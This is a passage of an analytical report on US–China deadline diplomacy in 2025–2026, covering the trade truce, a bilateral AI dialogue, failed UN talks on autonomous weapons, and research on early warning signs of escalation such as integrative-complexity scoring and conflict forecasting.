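| 9 October | China announces much wider controls on rare earths, including some goods made abroad, to start in stages |
| 10 October | Trump threatens an extra 100% tariff from 1 November, with new controls on critical software |
| 14 October | Each country begins charging port fees on the other's ships |
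| 25–26 October | Bessent and He agree the outline of a truce in Kuala Lumpur |
| 30 October | Trump and Xi settle the truce in Busan |

Trump's threat specified a date and a punishment. He left the demand implicit, but he clearly wanted China to lift its rare-earth controls. He also wrote that the tariff might come sooner, depending on what China did next, which made the deadline a less reliable guide to how much time Beijing had.

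The two sides reached a deal twenty days later, but it is less clear who coerced whom. China's controls also had starting dates, in November and December, and American manufacturers could not easily have replaced the minerals. Under the truce, Trump dropped his threatened tariff and China suspended the October controls for a year. Washington also suspended the affiliates rule and cut an existing tariff from 20% to 10%, in return for Chinese purchases of farm goods and action against fentanyl ingredients. China therefore faced lower American barriers at the end of October than it had in mid-September. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) says that Beijing's export controls helped pressure Washington into backing down.

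The Busan agreement is some evidence that dated threats work, but the United States, which made the most public one, gave up a good deal to get it. The leaders had also already planned to meet at the end of October, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in South Korea. That meeting would have put pressure on their officials even without Trump's 1 November deadline.

The dispute was probably much easier to settle than it would have been by January, because the 100% tariff and most of the new rare-earth controls had not yet taken effect. Each government could withdraw a measure that had so far done the other side little harm, and neither had to explain to its public why it was undoing something already in place.

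China kept the same trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, with the same mandate during this period. On 15 October Bessent publicly described Li, a Chinese vice minister of commerce, as "unhinged". Five days later China named someone else to Li's other post, as ambassador to the World Trade Organization, and some observers took this for a dismissal. Li still took part in the trade talks in Kuala Lumpur that weekend.

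Li himself had replaced an earlier negotiator, Wang Shouwen, in April 2025, when tariffs were near their peak, and the first truce followed within a month. But He Lifeng led the delegation, and both countries' tariffs had become ruinous, so there is little reason to credit Li with the truce.

### An AI dialogue run by trade negotiators

When talks on AI risk resumed in September 2026, Bessent and He also led them. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries discussed AI during their trade consultations, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names the two men as the dialogue's leaders and counts that September session as its first round. The White House published the plan for a dialogue and an incident channel on the night of 25 September.

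Since 2024, leadership of the talks had passed from a senior official and a department head to a cabinet secretary and a vice premier, and from national security officials and diplomats to people who mainly handle trade. The new leaders can get decisions from their presidents and could in principle trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another. But this arrangement also makes the AI talks depend on the trade talks. If a tariff dispute led He to stop taking Bessent's calls, there would be no separate pair of AI negotiators to carry on.

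Two days after the summit, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported Beijing's endorsement of the dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. It added that analysts saw value in the new working groups, although the summit produced no major breakthrough.

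In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He gave no date for these exchanges. The only deadline was for the next meeting, which the White House promised by November, as Berkowitz reported. UDN said that both governments had confirmed 27 November. As of early December, neither seems to have published an account of a meeting that day. It may have taken place without publicity or been postponed, or the two governments may have decided that their leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November was enough. A missed date would be a mild disappointment at most, since nothing lapses when it passes.

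The Shenzhen pledge that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI is much broader than the Lima pledge, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is also much less firm. Both governments put the Lima statement in writing. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from Shenzhen included the pledge. Bessent announced it in a television interview the next day. The pledge also doesn't specify which decisions it covers or what "involved" means.

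American officials say that safety and competition are separate subjects. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Bessent called them "two very different" matters when asked how they fit together. He said the US had to stay ahead in the race and that a rule about human involvement in military operations had nothing to do with competition. At about the same time, Trump told reporters that whoever wins in AI wins, and that the US and China would adopt some joint guardrails.

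So far the two countries have mostly kept AI talks separate from trade restrictions. A new American chip rule came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still talked about AI risk. The Lima agreement and the minerals ban of 2024 fit the same pattern. But none of these understandings limited what either country could build or buy. A limit on training very large models would affect which country leads in AI, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept one from a government that was also restricting its access to chips. China's delegation already raised those restrictions in Geneva in 2024.

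### How the truce moved to 10 January

For most of 2026 neither side hurried to extend the Busan truce. China Briefing's *US-China Relations in the Trump 2.0 Era* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in May that the US was "not in a rush" because things were stable. China's Commerce Ministry said an extension was in both countries' interest. The agreement to extend came with the September summit, about seven weeks before the truce was due to expire on 10 November, and added only two months, compared with the original truce's one year.

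Washington put its side into effect in early November, when the Commerce Department extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). The new date is 26 days after the end of the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi plan to meet on 14 and 15 December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that American planners were treating the summit as a setting for that meeting. Because the extension is short and expires soon after the summit, the leaders have something to settle there and officials have a few weeks to finish the details. It also creates another anxious deadline two months after the last one.

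Letting the truce lapse on 10 January would hurt both countries, but less evenly than a year earlier, because China has the stronger measure set to return. The American tariffs that the truce suspended rested on emergency powers, and the Supreme Court struck down tariffs of that kind early in 2026. The affiliates rule therefore seems to be the main American measure that would return automatically. On the Chinese side, The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) lists the additional controls on rare earths among the measures whose suspension ends that day.

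### The chip rule and Beijing's answer

The American chip rule of 16 November targeted computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by The Straits Times, had expected rented overseas data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The rule makes both harder to obtain, though how much harder depends on enforcement. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries' leaders and warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

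Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban on 24 November, three days before the suspension was due to end. It could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, which would have required no new announcement. On the day of the extension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines said it would buy 50 Boeing jets.

Chinese analysts gave fairly similar explanations for Beijing's restraint. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told reporters that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while the US worked out what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and still had a "re-escalation switch" if Washington's next move went further. Both men speak from inside the Chinese system and had reason to present restraint as strategy, but their accounts match what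 Beijing did.

Beijing had other reasons for patience. Xi faces a leadership congress in 2027 and has a political purge to manage. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January. Neither government can postpone the start of the new Congress, so Beijing has an incentive to settle what it can with Trump beforehand, although a deal with him would not bind Congress.

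Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought that China had probably already planned the extension in its minerals decision but might have announced it early as a message to Trump.

The divisions in Washington seem to have made it easier for Beijing to hold back, because it could blame the chip rule on hawkish officials and keep its good relations with the president. One weakness in this explanation is that Secretary of State Marco Rubio's department helped to draft the rule along with Bessent's, according to The Straits Times. Chinese officials may have believed that Trump was not behind the rule, or found it convenient to act as if he wasn't. Either way, the divisions gave Beijing an excuse not to retaliate, though it may not work a second time. The usual worry is the opposite, that mixed signals cause escalation.

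### A tariff with a condition attached

On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs on 14 economies for subsidising or otherwise sustaining too much manufacturing capacity. It based them on Section 301 of a 1974 trade law, which requires an investigation first (USTR, 2026). The rate on most Chinese goods would be 20%. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026), this includes the 12.5% tariff that Washington already charges on Chinese goods over forced labour.

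The new tariff would therefore add only 7.5 percentage points. *US tariffs target Chinese ‘overcapacity’* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the same increase in August, when officials planned to announce it before Xi's September visit, so the tariff was not a response to anything that happened in November. It would also restore roughly the level that the Supreme Court struck down, which Beijing had indicated in May it could tolerate.

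The threat attached to it, to raise the rate to 40%, was newer. Sources give three different conditions for the increase. Kelley Drye's summary says the rate would rise if China failed to deal with the problems the investigation found. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* says it would rise if trade talks broke down, and quotes an unnamed American official who said it could rise if Beijing broke the previous year's deal. Washington made similar threats to several other countries, but the proposed increases were much smaller, such as from 18% to 25% for Cambodia.

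This is not an ultimatum as defined here, because it has no date and no settled demand. Washington can decide later what counts as a failure, so it can easily back away. The vagueness also means Beijing can't be sure what would keep the rate at 20%. Iran had the same difficulty in 2025, when American terms kept shifting.

American procedure also makes the threat hard to use quickly.

| Date | What is due |
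|---|---|
| 14–15 December | Trump and Xi meet in Miami |
| 29 December | China's new controls on robots take effect |
| 5 January | Public comments on the American tariffs close |
| 10 January | The truce lapses |
| 25 January | Hearings on the tariffs begin |
| 27 January | China's suspension of its minerals ban lapses |

If the truce ended without a deal, Washington could not properly impose the 40% rate for at least two more weeks, because the hearing would not have begun. That delay might help by giving the two sides time to talk. A president who wanted to retaliate the same day would have to use another measure, probably export controls.

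### Robots, a warning to companies and the days before Miami

On 30 November China announced that exporters of certain advanced legged robots, their joints and their software would need licences from 29 December. The thresholds include a speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour and the ability to work above 55°C or below −30°C. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called this tit-for-tat, because Washington had restricted some foreign robots in July. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gave the official reasons as military uses such as reconnaissance and obligations to prevent the spread of weapons.

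The evidence for retaliation is mixed. The controls came two weeks after the chip rule and two weeks before Miami, which suggests retaliation. But they require licences and do not single out the US, and they exclude some two-legged robots, according to Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026). Beijing also gave advance notice to governments with which it has export-control dialogues. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University saw the controls as part of a systematic effort to identify technologies in which Chinese firms matter and bring them under licence. If he is right, Beijing was preparing measures for future bargaining more than responding to the latest American one. Licensing allows for such bargaining because officials can grant permits quickly or slowly.

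On the same day, American agencies warned companies that they could lose assets under new Chinese regulations if they obeyed American sanctions, and that China might stop some of their staff from leaving the country. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) adds that the warning contained no new sanctions, and that China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards. Washington was also complaining that China had not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths.

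Official contacts continued throughout. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Chinese and American officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and safety at sea in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit. On 3 December China's ambassador in Washington was still praising the meeting Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had held in Shenzhen, according to TASS's *Chinese diplomat hails trilateral summit as major step toward new model*. The Miami summit was then eleven days away, and neither government had announced a further extension of the truce.

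### Two episodes, one spiral

Judged by the four marks of a spiral, the two autumns look quite different.

| Mark | Autumn 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each move answers the last | Mostly yes | Mostly no |
| Gaps between moves shrink | Yes, from ten days to one | On paper, from nine days to five |
| The dispute spreads | Yes, to software, shipping and goods made abroad | Partly, to overseas data centres and robots |
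| Channels close | No, though Trump questioned whether to meet Xi | No |

In October 2025, Trump announced his tariff in response to China's controls, a day after China announced them. China set its port fees to start on the same day as the American ones. The first link, between the affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls, is the weakest. Rules as detailed as China's are hard to write in ten days, so Beijing had probably prepared them earlier and used the American rule as the occasion to announce them. Even so, the exchange was a spiral by any reasonable standard. It lasted about a month and ended before the fourth mark appeared.

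The moves of November 2026 came close together, but most of them had been in preparation for months. The tariff dates from August at the latest. China answered the chip rule with a threat and then a concession, and the robot controls were at most a response to an American measure from July. Hostile announcements became more frequent in the second half of the month because several slow procedures happened to finish at about the same time.

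This judgement could change, because outsiders don't know when Beijing began drafting the robot controls. A decision taken on 17 November would look much more like retaliation than one taken in August. China has also kept open the option of responding to the chip rule later, so it may still respond even though it had not done so by early December.

### A treaty by the end of 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons had the clearest deadline in AI diplomacy, and it failed in a different way, because the states in the talks never accepted it. In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that work without human control. Later that year the members of the CCW, the convention under which the talks take place, asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without saying whether it would be binding.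 The only deadline they agreed to was for the group to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, the day of the American chip rule. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The US, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November, but delegates argued through the night, and the attempt to win a mandate for a treaty failed shortly before five in the morning, mainly because Russia objected.

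They then adopted a weaker text, which asks states to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years. The conference's president explained that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

The Guardian described the night as a collapse, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement". There is evidence for both views. States moved from discussing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, which supporters had wanted for years. But they put off the question that had divided them all along, and the consensus rule will still protect the objectors in 2028, as it did in 2026. Anews also reports that procedural disputes stopped the conference from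 reviewing how states were applying the convention's existing rules, while civilian casualties were rising.

### Why the objectors felt so little pressure

An invented example illustrates the deadline's effect. Suppose supporters of a treaty value a mandate to negotiate binding rules at 10, a mandate that leaves the question open at 3, and no mandate at 0. An objecting state values binding rules at −10 and the open mandate at −1. If it blocks both mandates, it faces mild criticism, which it values at −2.

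With a few hours left, the objector will refuse the binding mandate, because its payoff is −10 with that mandate and −2 with no deal. It will accept the open mandate, which gives it −1. The supporters will accept it too, because they get 3 from the open mandate and 0 from no deal. A diplomat from the supporters' side told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse (*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, The News International, 2026).

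The deadline put pressure only on the supporters, because only they would lose something if the night ended without an agreement. An earlier date or a longer session would not have changed the objector's ranking. To get a binding mandate, the supporters would have had to impose a loss of more than 10 on the objector for a blocked conference, or offer it something that made the rules easier to accept. They had no obvious way to do either. In the US–China truce, by contrast, the deadline puts pressure on both governments because both lose something when the truce expires.

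The deadline produced an agreement late on the last night, as bargaining experiments would predict, but it was the one that required the least of the least willing state. The deadline could not achieve what Guterres wanted, though it probably helped a little, since there might have been no text at all without the conference.

The failure led to no retaliation for several reasons. Nobody had made a threat, so nobody had to carry one out or lose face by dropping it. The supporters had little to retaliate with, and punishing Russia over a drafting dispute would not have brought a treaty closer. The United States and Russia, the main military rivals, both objected to binding rules, so neither could treat the outcome as the other's victory. The disputed question was also easy to postpone, because the legal status of a future text, unlike a tariff rate, can be left undecided for two years.

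Avoiding escalation in talks on autonomous weapons is only a limited success. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots pointed out that armies are already using such technology, and delay hurts its critics more each year. States that keep developing these weapons in the meantime may also find the eventual rules harder to accept.

The supporters' real alternative to consensus in the CCW is to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. After the CCW failed to agree on a landmine ban in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate one separately, and they finished it the next year. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after another CCW conference fell short in 2006, and that treaty was finished in 2008. Enough states support negotiations on autonomous weapons to repeat this, since 163 backed a call for them in a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026. But the US, Russia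 and China have stayed out of both earlier treaties. A ban on autonomous weapons without them would put some reputational pressure on them but would not cover most of the relevant weapons, which is probably why so many states accepted two more years of talks in Geneva.

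## Warning signs that talks are turning hostile

The four marks of a spiral describe a dispute that is already escalating, and negotiators would like earlier warning. Researchers have tested whether leaders' language changes before a war and whether records of past violence can predict further violence. Diplomats also watch for cancelled meetings and replaced envoys, which are plausible signs but much less tested.

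### How coders score a text

Integrative complexity measures how far a text recognises more than one reasonable view of an issue and connects those views. Peter Suedfeld, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, worked with Philip Tetlock and others to develop the method of scoring political texts for it. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) describes a scale from 1 to 7. A paragraph gets 1 if it allows only one way of seeing the matter, 3 if it recognises at least two, and 5 if it also relates them to each other, for example as a trade-off. A 7 requires a general principle that explains how the views interact. The even numbers are for passages that only hint at the next level.

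Here are two invented comments on a chip rule:

- "This rule is an attack on our industry, and everyone knows it."
- "This rule answers a real security worry but also hurts firms with no link to the army, so inspecting the buyers might let Washington relax it."

The first would score 1. The second would score about 5, because the speaker accepts that the rule has a legitimate purpose and a real drawback, and suggests how to balance them. Without the part about inspections, it would score about 3. Coders ignore how friendly the speaker is, so "Peace is the only answer, and everyone knows it" would also score 1.

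For each leader and period, researchers gather the available texts, pick at least five paragraphs at random and average their scores. Before scoring, they remove whatever they can that would tell the coder who wrote a paragraph or when (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992, *Conceptual/integrative complexity*). New coders must reach about 85% agreement with an expert, which usually takes a workshop of up to two weeks.

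### Falling scores before wars

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored diplomatic messages from five crises for integrative complexity. The crises of 1914 and 1950 ended in war, while those of 1911, 1948 and 1962 ended peacefully. Leaders' messages scored significantly lower in the crises that led to war. As each crisis approached its climax, scores fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

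Five crises are a small sample, however many messages each one produced. Even if the two crises that became wars had the lowest average scores, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (*War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, 1977) scored the integrative complexity of UN General Assembly speeches about the Middle East from 20 of the years between 1947 and 1976. Scores fell in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, except in Soviet speeches. Israeli and Arab scores were low again in 1976, which the researchers suggested might reflect the civil war in Lebanon or might predict another major outbreak soon. The low scores were a false alarm as a warning of another war like that of 1973. Israel did send troops into southern Lebanon in March 1978, but by then Egypt's president had already visited Jerusalem, and Egypt and Israel signed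 a peace treaty in 1979.

*Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks* (Suedfeld and Bluck, 1988) examines nine surprise attacks. The attackers' scores fell between three months and two to four weeks beforehand. The victims' scores rose in the last weeks and dropped to the attackers' level only on the day of the attack. In a conflict spiral, scores tend to fall on all sides, so comparing the two sides might help to tell Jervis's ambitious rival from his frightened one. However, nine attacks are too few to rely on.

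The largest test is Morrison's *The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (2023), which used a computer program to score 1.3 million paragraphs from 95 American, British and Russian or Soviet leaders. There was enough text to cover 142 international crises since 1918. When scores were low in one two-month period, a crisis was more likely in the next. The effect looks modest, though. If Morrison's estimate is an ordinary logistic coefficient, a drop of 0.3 points would raise a 5% risk of crisis to about 7%. A 0.3-point drop is large, since average scores in the crises ranged only from 1.29 to 2.58.

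Morrison's dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (2024), found that lower integrative complexity scores went with more hostility, more reliance on violence and more deaths. Countries whose leaders had lower scores also responded more forcefully once a crisis had begun, but this link was no longer statistically significant after Morrison controlled for how serious the threat was and whether the crisis had started with violence. The scores were not significantly related to who initiated the violence, which is what a negotiator would most want to predict.

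In some crises, the complexity score would have been misleading. In November 1958, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to a new status for West Berlin. Soviet scores in that crisis, which did not lead to war, were among the highest in Morrison's data and American scores were among the lowest, so the side that issued the ultimatum sounded more open to other views. British scores were also among the highest at Munich in 1938, and Suedfeld and his co-authors use Munich to argue that complex reasoning isn't always wise.

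### What else lowers the score

Suedfeld and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure probably lowers scores by itself. This is a serious problem in talks with a deadline, because scores may fall as the date approaches even if nobody has become more hostile. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, Saddam Hussein's scores fell as a UN Security Council deadline drew near, but the fall alone can't show whether he was under strain or had stopped looking for a compromise. Election campaigns have a similar effect on American presidents, who tend to speak more simply before a vote than after it, so a low American score in October 2026 might have reflected the midterms more than relations with China.

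Leaders may also speak more simply to look firm. If so, their public statements should be simpler than their private ones. Suedfeld and colleagues report that two studies found this difference and three did not. They argue that a fall in complexity could be a warning sign of war whether it comes from rigid thinking or a deliberate effort to look firm.

It is reasonable to treat less balanced speeches as a warning sign as long as leaders don't know that anyone is scoring them. If they know, a government planning a hostile move could easily use a language model to make its speeches sound balanced. The best reply to this objection is that leaders planning surprise attacks already had good reason to sound reasonable, and their scores fell anyway.

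The research also comes from a small group of researchers. Suedfeld wrote in *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010) that he and his students had done most of the early studies, and Morrison worked at the same university. Computer programs now make independent tests easier, but the programs use different methods. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) presents a rival program and reports that it scored almost 25% higher for accuracy on the official coding test than earlier programs did. Two governments using different programs might therefore get different warnings from the same speech.

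Another textual sign is distortion in how each side reports the other's words. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) found that British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents in 1914 increasingly exaggerated the desire for power in the other side's statements and played it down in their own side's. The paper contrasts this with American and Soviet newspapers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Outsiders could check for the same distortion in AI talks by comparing a speech with the rival's summary of it, though one comparison between two crises is weak support for a warning system.

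### Forecasts from event data

Other researchers count what governments and armed groups do, using programs that extract who did what to whom from news reports. One archive of these records, ICEWS, holds more than 17 million events since 1995, each with a date, two actors, an event type and a score for how cooperative or hostile it was, according to *Dynamic Latent Space Modeling of Inhomogeneous Poisson Network Processes* (2026). Its successor, POLECAT, replaces more than 250 event codes with 18 types, as *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) explains.

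These records include sanctions as well as fighting, so in principle they could capture a dispute over chips. *A generalized Bayesian method for identifying local and global changepoints* (2026) uses 184 weeks of POLECAT data to find when patterns of conflict between countries changed. But the method searches a completed series, which is much easier than recognising a change in the week it happens. The records also leave out events that journalists don't report, such as two ministries quietly dropping a working-level meeting.

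Event counts are also very uneven. *Forecasting Geopolitical Events with a Sparse Temporal Fusion Transformer* (2025) looked at weekly counts of each type of event in Middle Eastern provinces. In weeks with any events, the median count was 3, but the top 1% of counts exceeded 120. A model can predict ordinary weeks well and still fail in the weeks with the most events, which are the most important to predict.

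Forecasts of deaths in war have the best public record. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025) reports that VIEWS, the forecasting system it runs with Uppsala University, correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. These forecasts help aid agencies decide where to send supplies, but the deadliest countries are easier to predict than it may seem, because a major war often continues from one year to the next.

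Forecasters have been much worse at predicting sudden change. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes a contest in which 15 teams predicted changes in violence. Most of the models were less accurate than a forecast of no change, and even the sophisticated ones tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places, according to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024).

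Escalation is hard to forecast partly because 87% of country-months in the VIEWS data have no recorded deaths, so the best single guess is usually zero. The organisers therefore asked for probabilities in the next contest. An average forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120, and only the second should worry a foreign ministry. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) found that even after a civil war starts, forecasts of how severe it will become still span a very wide range.

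Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, gives a clearer idea of how often alarms are right. She asked whether deaths in each of 22 countries would rise above 130% of their recent level in the following month. A simple statistical model was given eleven facts about recent violence, but not the country's name. Of 660 test cases, 132 were escalations. Her published rates imply that the model correctly predicted 78 of them and raised about 178 false alarms. About 30% of its escalation predictions were therefore right, compared with 20% if it had predicted escalation in every case.

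Two language models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, did worse overall when Nemkova gave them only the country and the month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least news coverage. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in Belarus, Iran, Israel or Poland, so it missed the one in Israel in October 2023. The statistical model caught all five escalations in those four countries, with about 17 false alarms. Both language models were old by 2026, so the test is weak evidence about newer ones.

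A period of calm can also mislead. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) sorted 310 test cases from five countries at war by how hard they should be to forecast. Violence had clear momentum in only 29, while 116 had a misleading dip shortly before the forecast period. The proportions may differ elsewhere.

These forecasts predict deaths or recorded events, not whether negotiations will fail or a trade dispute will escalate, so a government watching the US–China AI dialogue has no tested forecast to consult.

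### Why most alarms are false

A sign can be fairly accurate and still give mostly false alarms if the event it warns of is rare. Suppose that 5% of negotiating rounds collapse into escalation, and that a sign appears in 80% of those and 20% of the rest. These figures are hypothetical, because nobody has measured them for real negotiations. In 1,000 rounds, the result would be:

| | Sign appears | Sign doesn't appear |
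|---|---|---|
| Round collapses into escalation | 40 | 10 |
| Round doesn't | 190 | 760 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or about 17%, correctly predict escalation, so a minister who treats each one as proof that escalation is coming will usually be wrong. The sign is still useful because it raises the estimated risk from 5% to 17%, and its absence lowers it to 1.3%.

Waiting for a second warning sign helps if it is independent of the first. If both signs are equally accurate, they will appear together in 32 of the rounds that collapse and 38 of those that don't, so 46% of the rounds with both signs will collapse. But signs in diplomacy often share a cause. For example, a deadline can make leaders speak more simply, shorten the time between moves and prompt threats with dates. If the second sign always accompanies the first, the chance of collapse stays at 17%, the same as with one sign.

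Whether an alarm that is right 17% of the time justifies a response depends on how the losses from responding compare with the losses from escalation. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) makes this comparison for civil conflict, predicting outbreaks from more than four million newspaper articles and weighing the cost of unnecessary interventions against the damage that conflict would do. At 17%, a response that always prevents escalation is worth making if escalation would cause more than about six times the losses of responding.

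A phone call to the other side's negotiator would easily pass that test, but a pre-emptive tariff probably wouldn't. The tariff could cause escalation in some of the 190 harmless rounds, making the alarm seem correct.

### Six signs in AI talks

Outsiders can see the signs below at least some of the time. Researchers have compared only threats and changes of personnel across many real cases, and those cases were military disputes.

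| Sign | Evidence | Innocent explanation | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats with dates | Mixed. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had usually decided to fight, but crises with ultimatums didn't end in war more often | A wish to settle before a known date | Absent between the two governments |
| Shrinking intervals between countermeasures | Plausible. The 2025 trade war is the clearest case | Several slow procedures finish together | Present on paper |
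| New issues tied to the dispute | Plausible, from the same case | A search for a package deal | Partly present |
| Cancelled working-level meetings | Plausible. The Soviet walkout of 1983 came only after the talks had stalled | Full diaries, or leaders taking over the subject | None reported |
| Replaced delegates | Some. Malis linked changes of US ambassador to more military disputes | Rotation, promotion or a domestic purge | None reported |
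| Acts that exceed stated intentions | Plausible, mostly from simulated crises | An accident, or another agency acting alone | Disputed |

Neither of the main threats in November 2026 had a date. China warned of unspecified countermeasures to the chip rule, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, and Washington threatened a 40% tariff. The announcements came closer together over time, but mostly by coincidence.

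The Straits Times reported that the dispute had spread to rented data centres and robots, and that American lawmakers were close to agreeing a ban on Chinese cars. But neither government clearly linked the new issues to one another.

Cancelled meetings are harder to confirm. No outlet reported a cancellation, but governments rarely announce that they have cancelled a working-level meeting, and there is no public record of the AI session expected on 27 November. The lack of a reported cancellation is therefore weaker evidence than a report that the meeting took place.

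As far as the public record shows, neither Bessent nor He Lifeng lost his role. If China had removed He Lifeng, Washington could not have assumed that the talks were the reason. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body after its Standing Committee, and on 24 November China put a fourth Politburo member under investigation in the current round of purges.

The two governments would disagree about the last sign. Beijing complained that the chip rule violated understandings between the leaders, in effect accusing Washington of going further than it had promised. Trump distinguished between restricting the most advanced chips and letting American companies sell less advanced ones. Outsiders can't tell who is right without a published text of those understandings. China did less than it had threatened.

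On this evidence, the risk of escalation in late November was probably somewhat higher than usual, but the signs did not justify treating the talks as close to collapse. A much stronger warning would be either government calling off the Miami meeting, because both have publicly committed to it and could not easily blame a scheduling conflict.

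## Measures that can stop an escalation

A government that sees warning signs can respond without retaliating. If a truce is about to lapse, for example, it can usually start by asking to extend it.

### Moving the deadline

In December 1961 the six members of the European Economic Community had until the end of the year to agree on a common farm policy. Their ministers were still arguing at midnight on the 31st, so they stopped the clock, carried on as if the date had not changed and reached agreement on 14 January. Stopping the clock keeps the parties negotiating and spares them from announcing a failure. It works only if the negotiators control the deadline and a few more days are enough to settle their differences.

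In November 2013, Iran and six world powers signed an interim deal on Iran's nuclear program. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, gave up its stock of more highly enriched material and let inspectors into its enrichment plants daily. In return, it got limited relief from sanctions and some of its frozen money. The negotiators then missed deadlines in July 2014, November 2014 and June 2015 before reaching a final agreement on 14 July 2015, nearly twenty months after the interim deal.

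In the Iran nuclear talks, the interim deal probably mattered more than the deadline extensions. Because Iran had frozen its most worrying nuclear work, the other governments lost little by waiting. The US–China trade truce does not freeze any AI development, so extending it does not reassure a government that fears its rival's next breakthrough. An interim AI deal could reassure that government only by limiting something that affects the breakthrough.

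Each extension also makes the next deadline less believable. Suppose a rival thinks a government is equally likely to be soft and always extend its deadlines, or firm and extend them half the time.

| Extensions so far | Chance that the government is firm | Chance that it enforces the next deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 6% |

If a firm government extends its deadline three times and then enforces it, its rival will be almost completely surprised. The government can limit this surprise by asking for a concession in return for each extension. When negotiators extended the talks with Iran, Iran received about $700 million of its own money for each extra month and took further steps to convert its enriched uranium.

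Losing credibility matters most to a government that has issued an ultimatum. When both sides agreed the date and both would suffer if it passed without a deal, as with 10 January, they have much less credibility to lose, and extending is usually the better choice. The two governments could also change what happens if nobody acts, for example by letting the truce run until one side gives 60 days' notice. That would remove some of the pressure to settle, but the truce could no longer lapse just because talks had run past a deadline.

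### Conceding first

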